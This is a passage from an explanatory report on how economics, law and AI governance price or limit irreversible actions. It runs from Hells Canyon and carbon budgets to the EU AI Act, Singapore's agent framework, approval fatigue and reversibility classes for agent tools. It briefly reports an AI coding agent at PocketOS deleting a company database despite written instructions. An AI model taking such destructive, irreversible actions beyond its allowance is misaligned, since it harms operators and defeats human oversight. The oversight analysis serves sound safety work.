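$$0.8 - 2 + 0.95 \times 1.0 \times (1 + 0.8\rho).$$

If the firm waits, it spends nothing and can deploy next period, once it has seen how good AI has become. Its skill stays at 0.8, so deployment will pay only if quality exceeds 2.5. A pilot costs 0.12 and earns nothing, but it raises the firm's skill to 1.2, so later deployment will pay if quality exceeds about 1.67.

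| Expected quality of AI next period | Share of improvement captured (ρ) | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

The best choice depends heavily on how easily the firm can upgrade. Deploying now is better than piloting if the system captures more than about 48% of the improvement when expected quality is 1.8, or about 73% when expected quality is 2.4. Faster progress in AI can therefore be a reason to delay full deployment, even though it makes AI more valuable. Greater uncertainty about progress also favours piloting and waiting, because a firm that hasn't deployed can still choose not to if progress is disappointing.

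Tewari chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real firms. The model favours pilots in one respect, because it assumes the firm knows in advance exactly how much it will learn from one. In practice, a firm might learn nothing from a pilot that is still useful once the AI has changed. But the model also assumes that an easily upgraded system costs no more than other systems, which favours deploying now.

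### When a rival may move first

Tewari accounts for competition by subtracting a fixed amount from the value of waiting or piloting, which makes immediate deployment more attractive. In practice, the loss from waiting depends on what a rival does, and the rival faces the same decision. Economists call models that include both sides' decisions option games, because they combine the option to wait with game theory.

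Suppose two firms are each about to launch a service based on the same new technology. There is a 70% chance that the technology is sound, in which case the market is worth 120. If the firms launch at the same time, each gets 60. If one launches first, it gets 110 and the other gets 10. There is a 30% chance that the technology has a serious flaw, in which case any firm that has launched loses 100. A year of testing would reveal the flaw, and a firm that had waited would then not launch.

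Each firm can expect (0.7 × 60) − (0.3 × 100) = 12 if both launch now, and 0.7 × 60 = 42 if both wait. The table shows the expected result for one firm.

| | Rival launches now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Launch now** | 12 | 47 |
| **Wait** | 7 | 42 |

Each firm does better by 5 if it launches now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore launch and get 12 each, although each would get 42 if both waited. The information from testing is as valuable as it would be without a rival, but competition makes waiting for it the worse choice for each firm.

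Whether the firms launch or wait depends on the size of the head start. If the first firm would get 100 and the latecomer 20, launching alone would be worth 40, less than the 42 from waiting together. A firm whose rival had launched would also do better to wait, since it could expect 14 from waiting and 12 from launching. Both firms would therefore test the technology first.

With the original numbers, any charge above 5 for launching before the tests would make both firms wait, if both had to pay it. If only one firm adopts the charge, it waits and can expect 7, while its rival launches and can expect 47. Customers then still face the 30% chance of a flaw.

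## How have other fields priced or capped what cannot be undone?

Someone has to work out such a charge and make both firms pay it. Economists and regulators have faced the same problem with land, wildlife and the climate since the 1950s, and statisticians have faced it with personal data since the 2000s. Some of their methods price the loss, while others limit it without setting a price.

### A break-even price for Hells Canyon

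In the 1960s, power companies wanted to dam the Snake River in Hells Canyon. They could estimate the value of the electricity, but nobody could estimate the value of the canyon. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled in Udall v. Federal Power Commission that the commission, which licensed dams, had to consider whether anyone should build one there at all. The economist John Krutilla then testified to the commission. Banzhaf (2017) links the episode to a change in post-war politics, as people came to see the environment as something to enjoy and not only as an input to production.

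Krutilla and his colleagues calculated how much the canyon would have to be worth in the first year for preserving it to be better than building the dam, rather than trying to value it in full.

Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, put the present value of the most profitable dam at $13.8 million. They expected the value of the untouched canyon to grow, because more people would want to visit and each would pay more as incomes rose, while nobody could make another canyon. Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, calculated that one dollar of benefit in the first year, growing in this way, was worth $172.35 in total at a discount rate of 9%. The break-even value is therefore

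$$\frac{13{,}809{,}000}{172.35} \approx 80{,}122 \text{ dollars}.$$

State game officials had surveyed the canyon's visitors. Valued at $5 for a day's fishing and $10 to $25 for a day's hunting, the canyon's existing uses were worth about $895,000 in the first year, eleven times the break-even figure.

A conventional analysis would have compared that $895,000 with the dam's average benefit of $2.9 million a year and supported building the dam. The economists concluded the opposite, partly because competing power stations would become cheaper over time, which cut the dam's net value by about half.

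The canyon's expected growth in value mattered even more. If its value had stayed constant, each dollar a year would have been worth only $11.11 (1 ÷ 0.09), and the break-even figure would have been $1.24 million, more than the $895,000. Fisher and colleagues tried other growth and discount rates, and their highest break-even figure was only $147,422, but every case in their table assumed that demand would grow quickly for decades.

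The method is convenient because analysts can leave out whatever is hardest to value. Krutilla and Cicchetti did not estimate fish losses outside the area or the option value of the canyon's rare geology and wildlife. They didn't need to, because the value of fishing and hunting alone passed the threshold. If that value had been $50,000, someone would have had to judge whether everything else was worth another $30,000.

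The figure bound nobody. Congress settled the dispute in 1975 by making the canyon a national recreation area and ruling out the dam.

### A floor under wild species

A rare plant that nobody has studied may have no measurable use comparable to fishing or hunting. In 1952 the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a safe minimum standard for such cases. Society would keep enough of a living resource for it to recover, and would treat the cost as an insurance premium. The standard is measured in physical units, such as breeding pairs or acres of habitat, and biologists estimate the minimum.

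Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, gave the rule its best-known form: avoid extinction unless the social costs are unacceptably large. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a species worth $1 million that costs $1.1 million to save should go extinct. Bishop's rule would probably save it, because the extra $100,000 is hardly an unacceptable cost. He saw the question of how much is too much as one about dividing resources between generations, which biological data can't settle.

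Bishop based the rule on the game theory principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, later found that this principle can support either preservation or extinction, depending on how one describes the uncertainty.

For example, suppose that saving a plant costs 5 and that a disease does damage of 100 unless doctors have a cure. In one version, the plant certainly contains the cure, but the disease may never arrive. The worst outcome is a loss of 5 with the plant and 100 without it, so the principle favours saving it. In the other version, the disease is already here, but the plant may not contain the cure. The worst outcome of saving the plant is now a loss of 105, because society may pay for it and still suffer the disease, while the loss without the plant is 100. The principle therefore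 favours letting the plant go extinct, even if there is a 90% chance that it would end the disease. Ready and Bishop still found the safe minimum standard intuitively appealing, but concluded that game theory could not justify it.

The United States tried something close to this rule. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped work on the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because the Endangered Species Act protected a small fish, the snail darter, and made no exception for cost. Congress then created a committee of senior officials who could exempt projects from the Act. The committee refused to exempt Tellico, partly because just finishing the dam would have cost more than it was worth. Congress exempted it anyway in 1979, so in practice the body with the final say decided which costs were unacceptable.

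(Biologists later found snail darters in other rivers, and the government took the fish off its list of threatened species in 2022.)

### A cap on the world's carbon dioxide

A floor can protect one species or one site, but it is less useful when harm comes from billions of small acts, such as car journeys, that each make almost no difference.

The warming caused by carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the total amount people have emitted. Scientists can therefore estimate how much more people could emit before warming passes a given level, and they call this amount the remaining carbon budget.

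The latest estimate of the remaining carbon budget comes from the Global Carbon Project, an international research group. Portfolio's *Megtorpanó kibocsátás, gyorsuló melegedés* (2026) reports that, from the start of 2027, 150 billion tonnes of CO2 remain for a 50% chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C, and 1,035 billion tonnes for 2 °C. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026. At that rate, the 1.5 °C budget would last about three and a half years.

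Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, explain how they calculate such a figure. From the limit of 1.5 °C, they subtract 1.24 °C for the average human-caused warming in 2016–2025, and another 0.10 °C for the future effect of emissions other than carbon dioxide. That leaves 0.16 °C. They estimate that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds 0.45 °C, so the budget from the middle of that decade is

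$$\frac{0.16}{0.45} \times 1000 \approx 356 \text{ billion tonnes}.$$

They then subtract about 220 billion tonnes, nearly all of it emitted by the end of 2025. This leaves about 136 billion tonnes, close to their published figure of 130 billion from the start of 2026.

The remaining carbon budget is very sensitive to small errors. If the estimate of past warming is wrong by a tenth of a degree, the budget changes by 222 billion tonnes, which is more than all that remains. Forster and colleagues also note that the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller depending on other emissions, such as methane. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), a budget of 130 billion tonnes gives a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C, but an 83% chance allows only 30 billion.

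Estimates of the remaining carbon budget change with new research as well as new emissions. Between the start of 2020 and the start of 2026, the estimate fell by about 370 billion tonnes, though people emitted only about 250 billion. Most of the other roughly 120 billion came from better models of how much warming will appear as the air gets cleaner, because some air pollution cools the planet. In 2025, people emitted about 42 billion tonnes, but Climate Change Tracker explains that the estimate stayed at 130 billion because human-caused warming had risen less than scientists expected.

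In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to pursue a limit of 1.5 °C of warming, and scientists estimate how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit within it. But no one has the authority to stop further emissions when that budget runs out. The world would then have to remove carbon dioxide from the air to get back below the limit. Forster and colleagues think that removing a tonne roughly cancels emitting one if the overshoot is small, but in some models removal works less well after larger overshoots. In dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), the geographer Julia Pongratz says that a full year of removal by new technologies offsets only about 30 minutes of fossil emissions.

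### A deposit against the worst case

In 1990, the economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed that firms post an environmental assurance bond before anyone knows how much harm a new activity will do. A regulator would estimate the largest damage the activity could plausibly cause, and the firm would deposit that amount in an account that earns interest. The regulator would return part of the money whenever the firm showed that the worst case had not happened or would be less serious than estimated. If harm occurred, the deposit would pay for repairs and compensation.

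Suppose a firm wants to store chemicals underground, and the regulator thinks a leak could do $10 million of damage. The firm deposits $10 million. After five years of measurements, the firm shows that a leak could do no more than $4 million of damage, so it gets $6 million back. If a leak then does $3 million of damage, the deposit pays for it, and the firm can eventually recover the remaining $1 million.

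A firm that causes no harm still loses money on its deposit, because it could have earned more elsewhere. If its own investments would earn 8% and the account pays 3%, a $10 million deposit costs it $500,000 a year. That gives the firm a reason to find out quickly how dangerous its activity is, which waiting alone wouldn't give anyone.

In 1993 the economist Jason Shogren and two colleagues objected that many firms don't have the cash. A small firm with a safe product could fail to enter the market just because its worst case is expensive. Shogren and his colleagues also worried that a regulator might find excuses to keep the money.

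Costanza and Laura Cornwell had answered a version of this objection in 1992. They argued that a firm that can't cover the damage it might do is asking the public to cover it instead. Small firms could pool their resources through an association or choose a less dangerous activity. They also pointed to construction, where builders routinely post bonds to guarantee that they will finish a job. A builder usually buys the guarantee from a surety company for a fee, so it doesn't have to set aside the whole sum.

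This reply is convincing when the worst case is limited and familiar enough for a surety company to assess, but weaker when the damage could exceed what any company can pay or when regulators relax the requirement. American coal companies must post bonds to restore the land they mine, and regulators can return 60% of the bond once a company has refilled and reshaped the land. But the law also lets regulators accept a financially strong company's own promise instead of a bond from someone else. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy all relied on such promises, and all three filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016.

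A bond also works better for compensable harm than for irreversible harm. The money can pay to replant a hillside, but it can't bring back a species that lived only there.

### An allowance for revealing personal data

A hospital that publishes statistics about its patients reveals a little about each of them. One table may be harmless, but someone who combines enough tables can work out facts about individuals. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists introduced in 2006, is a way to limit how much all the tables together reveal about any one patient.

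The hospital adds random noise to each answer, so that the answer would be almost as likely if any one patient's record were missing. Let *D* and *D*′ be two databases that differ by one person's record, and let *M* be the procedure that produces the noisy answer. The procedure satisfies differential privacy at level ε if, for every set *S* of possible answers,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

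A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most *e*^0.1, or about 1.11.

Suppose the hospital sets a total allowance of 1. A researcher asks how many patients have diabetes, at a cost of 0.5. A second question costs 0.3 and a third costs 0.2. Together, the answers can change the probabilities by a factor of at most

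$$e^{0.5} \times e^{0.3} \times e^{0.2} = e^{1} \approx 2.72.$$

Multiplying the factors means adding their exponents, so the hospital can track how much of its allowance it has used by addition, a rule called basic composition. After the third question, the hospital has used up its allowance and must refuse a fourth, even one that looks harmless. If an insurer had thought there was a 50% chance that a particular man was in the database, the three answers could raise that to at most 73%.

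The used part of the allowance does not return, even after a year, because the researcher has already seen the answers and may have saved them. If the hospital renewed its allowance of 1 every day for the same records, the total privacy loss over a month could reach 30. In 2017, researchers who examined differential privacy on Mac computers criticised Apple for renewing its allowance daily.

Simple addition can overstate the loss. A hundred questions at 0.1 each add up to 10 under basic composition. A more advanced theorem lowers the total to about 6.3, if the hospital accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails. The hospital can then answer more questions within the same limit, but it still can't undo the privacy loss from questions it has already answered.

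The mathematics does not determine how large the allowance should be. For the 2020 census tables that states use to draw voting districts, a US Census Bureau committee chose a total of 19.61, up from 12.2 in earlier test data, after users asked for more accurate figures. Taken literally, 19.61 permits a factor of more than 300 million, so the formal guarantee is weak, although the actual loss of privacy may be far smaller.

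A data holder knows the maximum privacy loss from each answer because it chooses how much noise to add. A regulator of dams or chemicals has no equivalent way to know the maximum harm. Proposed budgets for AI agents use the same kind of running total, but whoever keeps the total has to estimate how much each action adds to it.

### Reporting the loss without pricing it

American law has referred to irreversibility for more than fifty years without quantifying it. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. As amended in 2023, the Act requires the statement to cover "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources" that the action would involve.

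The word "Federal" was new in 2023. The original text covered commitments of resources in general. The change appears to narrow the duty, perhaps by leaving out private farmland that a federally approved project would destroy, but the Act does not define the phrase.

It does not define "irreversible" or "irretrievable" either. Agencies commonly use "irreversible" for losses such as extinction or the removal of ore, and "irretrievable" for benefits lost for a time. For instance, nobody can harvest timber from a strip of forest while a road runs through it, even though trees could grow there again later.

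The National Environmental Policy Act puts no price or cap on irreversible losses. An agency can report that a mine will permanently destroy a spring and then approve the mine. The Supreme Court said in 1989 that the Act forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. Opponents can ask a court to send back an inadequate environmental impact statement, which may delay a project, but they can't win by showing that the loss is too large.

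The duty does force agencies to identify when a commitment becomes irreversible. In Conner v. Burford (1988), a federal appeals court considered the sale of oil and gas leases in Montana's national forests. Drilling was years away and would need further permits. But under some leases, the government had given up the right to forbid drilling altogether. The court held that selling those leases was already an irreversible commitment, so the agencies had to write their statement before selling them.

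### What someone has to know first

None of these methods removes the need for information, but they need different kinds.

| Method | What someone has to know |
|---|---|
| Break-even price | What the irreversible project is worth, and how that value and the value of preservation will change over time |
| Safe minimum standard | The level below which the resource can't recover, and who may declare the cost unacceptable |
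| Carbon budget | How the harm depends on the total, how much people have already emitted, and what level of harm to allow |
| Assurance bond | The worst plausible damage, and what evidence would show that it has not happened |
| Privacy allowance | The most that each answer can reveal, and every answer that anyone has released |
| US reporting duty | Which resources the action would commit for good, and at which step |

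If the Global Carbon Project overlooks a small source of emissions, its estimate is slightly wrong. But a hospital's privacy guarantee is worthless if the hospital overlooks a single release of its raw patient records, even if it accounted for every other answer correctly.

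## What do AI laws, official guidance and company rules require for irreversible actions?

Current AI rules mostly treat irreversibility either as a factor in judging how risky a system is or as a reason to get a person's approval before an agent acts. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, while Singapore's framework for AI agents and the rules AI companies write for their own models are voluntary.

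### Reversibility in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and the European Commission can add a use in the same areas if it is at least as dangerous as those already listed. Article 7 gives the Commission eleven criteria for judging this. One is how easily people can correct or reverse the system's outcomes with the technical means available (current text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

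Read literally, this criterion can't help the Commission tell which of two harmful uses does more lasting damage. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible, and those are the only harms that allow the Commission to add a use. Suppose a system wrongly refuses a woman's welfare payment, and the office corrects the mistake the next morning with full back pay. If the refusal harmed her fundamental rights, Article 7 treats it as not easily reversible, just like an error that leaves a patient paralysed.

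Another criterion is whether existing law gives people effective redress other than claims for damages, so the Commission can't treat a use as safer just because its victims could sue for money.

Reversibility is only a criterion here, with no fixed weight, and it applies to whole categories of system. A company that already runs a high-risk system doesn't have to score each decision by how reversible it is.

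The Act is stricter about tests. Under Article 60, a company may test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before selling it only if people can effectively reverse and disregard its predictions, recommendations and decisions. This condition applies whatever the test's benefits. An employer testing recruitment software, for example, would have to be able to discard the software's ranking of applicants and read the applications again.

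The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the reversibility criterion in Article 7. According to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the regulation delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by 12 months for regulated products.

The amendments changed which tests have to be reversible. They extended Article 60, including its reversibility condition, to one group of products that already have their own EU safety laws. For a second group, which includes cars and aircraft, they added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests. Article 60a carries over conditions (d) to (j) from Article 60 but leaves out (k), which requires reversibility.

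There may be a practical reason for this, since nobody can reverse a car's decision to brake after it has braked. The tests still need qualified supervisors and a high level of protection for health and safety. Article 60a also keeps the consent rules, so participants must be told how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded, even though the article doesn't require that anyone be able to reverse them.

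### Irreversible incidents and the two-day deadline

The Act also uses irreversibility to define one kind of "serious incident" that companies must report: a "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". The July amendments did not change this wording. The definition also covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, none of which has to be irreversible.

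Suppose an AI system that controls a power grid fails, and a city loses electricity for six hours before engineers fully restore it. The disruption is serious, but it may not be irreversible, and the Act doesn't define the word. Every power cut is irreversible if the lost hours count, but very few are if only lasting damage to the grid counts. Either way, the company would have to report the failure if it caused a death or serious damage to property.

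A company must report an irreversible disruption within two days of becoming aware of it, compared with ten days for a death and fifteen for most other incidents. Two days may be too soon to know whether the disruption is irreversible. Railway, for example, needed more than a day to find out whether it could recover PocketOS's data. The Act partly allows for this by letting companies send an incomplete report first.

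This category may also apply less often than its wording suggests. If a provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. In draft guidance from September 2025, the Commission proposed applying this exception to sectors such as critical infrastructure under the EU's NIS 2 cybersecurity directive, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. Providers would then report many irreversible disruptions under the cybersecurity rules instead.

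### A proposed threshold for irreversible harm

In the preprint *Beyond Remediation*, Duseja (2026) compares the AI Act with British and OECD frameworks and with the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Duseja finds these frameworks strong on harms that authorities can detect, contain, trace to someone and largely repair, but finds no explicit threshold at which repair is no longer enough and regulators should require more safeguards in advance. NIST began separate work on standards for AI agents in early 2026.

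The preprint proposes a threshold called the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline. Harm counts as effectively irreversible if nobody can restore what was damaged to "functional equivalence" within a period that matters for policy. To cross the baseline, the harm must also damage trust or reputation across many decisions and spread through networks faster than any central authority can correct it.

Duseja then assigns each kind of harm to one of four tracks:

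| Kind of harm | Response |
|---|---|
| A product causes harm that people can repair | Ordinary remedies, such as corrections and penalties |
| A product causes irreversible harm that stays local | Strict liability, so the company pays even if it was not careless |
| A product causes irreversible harm that spreads through society | Precautions in the design of the system |
| Automation works as intended but eliminates jobs | Economic policy, such as retraining |

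The third track's precautions include human oversight that leaves a record and auditable limits on how uncertain a system may be when it makes a decision. Developers would also add steps that slow users down and would record where content came from.

The second and third tracks are hard to tell apart beforehand. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a teacher and only a few parents see it, the harm stays local and strict liability applies. If it spreads to millions, the same answer belongs on the third track, where precautions help only if the developer built them in before anyone asked about the teacher. Developers and regulators would therefore have to predict how far a system's mistakes could spread. Duseja offers a scoring guide to make these classifications more consistent, but doesn't set a price or a budget for irreversible harm.

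### Singapore's checkpoints for agents

The most detailed official guidance on agents is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The current version, 1.5, came out in May and was updated in June. The framework uses reversibility both as a criterion and as a trigger for approval.

IMDA's framework lists reversibility as one of several risk assessment factors that affect how much harm a mistake could do. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that emails people outside the company. It also warns that a change may be hard to undo if it creates further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. The framework gives no formula for combining reversibility with the other factors.

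IMDA then advises organisations to require a person's approval at significant points in an agent's work. These include irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. High-stakes actions are a separate category, so a company that follows the advice would also require approval for a high-stakes change that it could later undo. Two more categories cover unusual behaviour and limits set by users, such as requiring approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

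Since the first version in January, IMDA has responded to feedback from more than 60 companies by adding other risk factors, including how complex a system is and whether an outside company supplies it. It also added advice on checking whether the people who approve actions are still paying attention. These main changes don't concern reversibility itself.

One of the new case studies describes how Dayos, a business software company, built controls around reversibility for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step.

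About 60% of requests fell into the lowest tier, which Dayos describes as fully reversible. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer must approve it. The agent isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security settings.

The lowest tier includes password resets and requests for access. If the agent gives the wrong employee access, Dayos can withdraw it, but the employee may already have read confidential files. A reviewer who discovers the mistake two weeks later can't undo any disclosure.

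### What companies tell their agents

AI developers also give their models general instructions about irreversible actions. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful with potentially destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when an agent works on its own. Anthropic adds that asking a person is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. The constitution also lists reversibility among the factors to weigh when an action could cause harm.

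OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. Under its 2025 edition, models should limit the irreversible harm they could expect to cause by misunderstanding an instruction. When working more independently, a model should stay within a scope agreed with the user. This scope covers which side effects are acceptable, such as spending time or money, and when the model must stop for approval.

Both documents come closer than the AI Act to weighing individual actions, but they leave the weighing to the model. PocketOS's agent, which ran on a Claude model, deleted the database three months after Anthropic published its constitution. IMDA recommends controls outside the model where possible. If an agent must not delete a database, its operator should remove the agent's permission to delete it rather than rely on a written instruction, which the agent may ignore or "forget".

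Coding agents often have controls of this kind. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent and another of IMDA's case studies, can read files without approval. It needs approval to edit them, and the approval expires at the end of the session. It also needs approval to run commands on the computer, but that approval is permanent for a given project or command.

These defaults don't closely match how reversible each action is. Approval for commands lasts longer than approval for edits, even though a command can delete a whole project along with its history, while programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files and can undo a bad edit. To compensate, CodeBuddy checks for suspicious commands and asks for approval again when it finds one, even if the user has already approved similar commands.

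### Do people read what they approve?

Approval protects against irreversible actions only if the person giving it notices the bad ones. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. The company treated approval fatigue as a reason to automate some of these decisions.

IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals, and warns that a low rate may mean they are approving everything automatically. A low rate could also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. If ten of an agent's 1,000 requests are mistakes, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of the requests, only one percentage point less than someone who clicks "yes" without looking.

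IMDA also suggests measuring how long people take to respond. Response time is more informative for complicated requests, since nobody can properly review a long database command in one second. But a slow response doesn't show that the review was careful, because the reviewer may have been doing something else.

A company could test its reviewers by adding requests it knows are wrong, with the actions disabled. If a reviewer approves 15 out of 20 of these, she is missing three-quarters of the mistakes. Unlike her overall approval rate, this figure doesn't depend on how often the agent is right.

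Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

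That is reasonable for edits they can undo, but much less useful for irreversible actions, because an interruption can come too late, as it would have at PocketOS.

Operators can make approval more useful by asking for it less often and explaining each request better. CodeBuddy describes complicated commands in plain language, including any side effects. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and suggests requiring reviewers to write down their reasons before deciding on high-risk actions. It also advises refusing actions by default when the approval system fails or nobody is available to answer. This prevents an irreversible action from going ahead unchecked, but the operator needs a different default when delay is dangerous, as with the stolen customer records.

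### How close the rules come to a budget

None of these provisions of the AI Act puts a price on irreversibility or limits its total. Article 9 comes closest, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system to judge that both the risk from each hazard and the "overall residual risk" are acceptable. But the provider doesn't have to express this overall risk as a number or add to it each time the system acts.

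IMDA's framework doesn't set a cumulative limit either, so an agent can still spend a lot through purchases that are each too small to need approval. *The Controllability Trap* describes an irreversibility budget for military agents that would count small actions together, but the budget is only a research proposal.

One of IMDA's case studies comes closer. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources sets a maximum for the combined bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware then blocks any total above this limit, whatever the agent says.

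Suppose base salaries come to $1 million and the margin is 5%, so the limit is $1.05 million. If the agent lists every employee twice in one transfer, the hardware blocks the $2 million transfer. If it instead sends two correct-looking transfers of $1 million, each is below the limit, and the hardware will stop the second only if it keeps a running total for the month.

Even with a running total, this would be a spending limit and not an irreversibility budget. A payment to a current employee, which the company can recover from next month's wages, would use up as much of the limit as an equal payment to a fraudster who will disappear with the money.

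## How is the reversibility of an AI agent's action graded?

A payroll system could treat those two payments differently only if it judged before each transfer how much of the money the company could get back. Some researchers assign every tool a reversibility class in advance. Others use a program that searches for a way to undo the action, or a planner that calculates what undoing it would cost.

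### Compensating steps and lost options

The oldest of these ideas comes from databases. A program that makes a long series of changes can keep other programs waiting until it finishes. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a program into a series of short steps, which they called a saga, and letting other programs use the database between steps. Each step has a compensating step. If the saga can't finish, the database runs the compensating steps for the steps already completed.

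Suppose a travel website books a flight and a hotel for a customer, can't find her a rental car, and cancels both bookings. Before the cancellation, another customer may have seen that the flight was full and taken the train. Cancelling frees the seat but doesn't bring him back, so compensation repairs the effects of a saga without restoring everything as it was.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) looks at the situations an agent can no longer bring about. The paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. It defines how reachable a state *s* is from the agent's current state *x* as

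$$R_\gamma(x; s) = \max_{\pi}\, E\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;\, s)}\right].$$

*N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *s* under the strategy π, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count for less. With γ = 0.9, a state the agent can reach in exactly three steps scores 0.9³, or about 0.73, and a state it can never reach scores 0.

The agent loses points for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. A cleaning robot that moves a vase loses few points, because it can move the vase back. If it breaks the vase, it loses more, because it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact.

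Calculating this requires a model of every state and of what every action does. A researcher can write one for a simulated room, but nobody has one for a company's email, bank accounts and customers.

### Giving each tool a class

Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, published in November 2026, requires much less information. A person assigns each tool to one of five classes in advance.

| Class | What it takes to undo the action | Suggested policy |
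|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action has no outside effect | Act freely |
| R1 | Restoring the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
| R2 | A known further step, at a limited and predictable cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Ask first, or use an approved budget |
| R3 | Another person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without authorisation |

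An action belongs in R1 only if it can be exactly reversed, which requires that the earlier state was fully recorded, that the agent has the authority to restore it, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log of past changes may satisfy only the first of these conditions. If an agent overwrites an employee's salary, the log shows the old figure, but the agent may not have permission to restore it, and the bank may already have paid the wrong amount.

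The same tool can do harmless and harmful things, so the classifier also checks the details of each call. A tool starts in the class of its broadest effect, and a list of rules can lower the class for narrower uses. For payroll, an operator could put bank transfers in R4 and add a rule that lowers them to R2 when the money goes to a current employee's account. The classifier assigns R4 to any tool it doesn't recognise.

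Waghmare and Sufi advise writing these rules to describe safe calls, because a call with no obviously dangerous word can still do damage. For example, a database command beginning with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can also run a function that changes something.

An operator can also lower an action's class by preparing for recovery. If the system copies a private file before the agent edits it, and confirms that the copy exists, the edit can count as R1. If the copying fails, the edit goes back to its original class.

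Deliberate disclosure stays in R4 no matter what the operator prepares, but this rule doesn't cover notifications that accompany another change. Suppose an agent moves a meeting and the calendar automatically emails a client. Under the scheme, the grade depends on whether the agent can move the meeting back, even though doing so wouldn't undo what the client learned. Waghmare and Sufi accept that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

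### Searching for a way back

A reversibility class assigned in advance may not fit the situation when the agent acts. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that, just before the agent makes each change, looks for a way to undo it.

Someone first writes a catalogue of which of the agent's tools undo which others. When the agent proposes a change, the program looks up the possible undo steps, checks them against the current database and scores each one. In the table, *w* and *l* are both between 0 and 1: *w* is how confident the catalogue's author is in the entry, and *l* is the share lost in recovery, for example to a cancellation fee.

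| What the catalogue records | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the change | *w* |
| The agent can undo the change while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool partly makes up for the change | *w* × (1 − *l*) |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system, such as an email | 0 |

If undoing a change takes several steps, the program uses the lowest score among those steps. It blocks the change if that score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete way to undo the change.

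Suppose an airline's agent wants to move a passenger to a later flight. The agent could move her back, but she would have to pay a fare difference. If *w* is 0.9 and *l* is 0.1, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81, and the program allows the change. If *l* is 0.15, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.765, and the program blocks it.

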